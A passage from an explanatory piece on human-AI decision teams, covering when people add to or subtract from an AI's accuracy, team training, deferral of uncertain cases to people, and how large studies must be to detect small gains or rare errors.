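The WoofNette models were about as accurate as the participants because Mahmood and colleagues stopped the training early. In additional simulations, they stopped training at different levels of accuracy. The team-trained adviser stayed ahead at every level they tried, but its lead varied. Nobody has repeated the live trial with a much stronger pair of models.

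Another experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, shows how much the gap in ability can matter. The AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI.

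Kong and colleagues' model shows that a stronger AI can turn a gain into a loss even if people treat it in exactly the same way. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time alone, that their evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's, and that they give the AI's evidence 0.285 of its ideal weight, as the researchers estimated from real users. Their formula then gives these accuracies:

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
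|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 95% |
| Team that weighs the evidence ideally | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Team that underweights the AI | 75.5% | 93.1% |

An imperfect team still beats either member alone when the AI is the weaker one, but with the stronger AI, the person lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and even an ideal user could add only 0.8 points. In their data, GPT-4o alone likewise beat the people using it, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b was at the point where teams stop being useful.

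A gain in a live study with a 67% accurate model is poor evidence that team training would help with a 95% accurate one. Team training can add less to the stronger model, and sacrificing standalone accuracy does more harm, because users of a strong model do best when they follow it almost every time. Training could help mainly by getting people to follow the model more often and by finding the few cases where they know better.

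Deferral makes the second of these easier to test. Agarwal and colleagues forecast that people would add 0.4 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by deciding the 13.9% of statements deferred to them. A gain that small would be hard to detect in a trial that covered all the statements. On the deferred statements alone, the forecast gain is 0.4 ÷ 0.139 = 2.9 points. If researchers already knew Sol's accuracy on those statements from a large stored set, about 230 people making 18 decisions each would be enough to detect it.

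People may also be worth including for reasons that average accuracy doesn't capture, such as catching a rare but disastrous error. For such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring teams by how much harm their errors do, which is close to team utility. But studies must be very large to measure rare errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would turn up only two or three times in 2,340 decisions, and the MASAI trial had to screen more than 100,000 women to find 600 cancers. Researchers could fill a smaller study with difficult cases, but the galaxy experiment suggests that people would then judge those cases differently.
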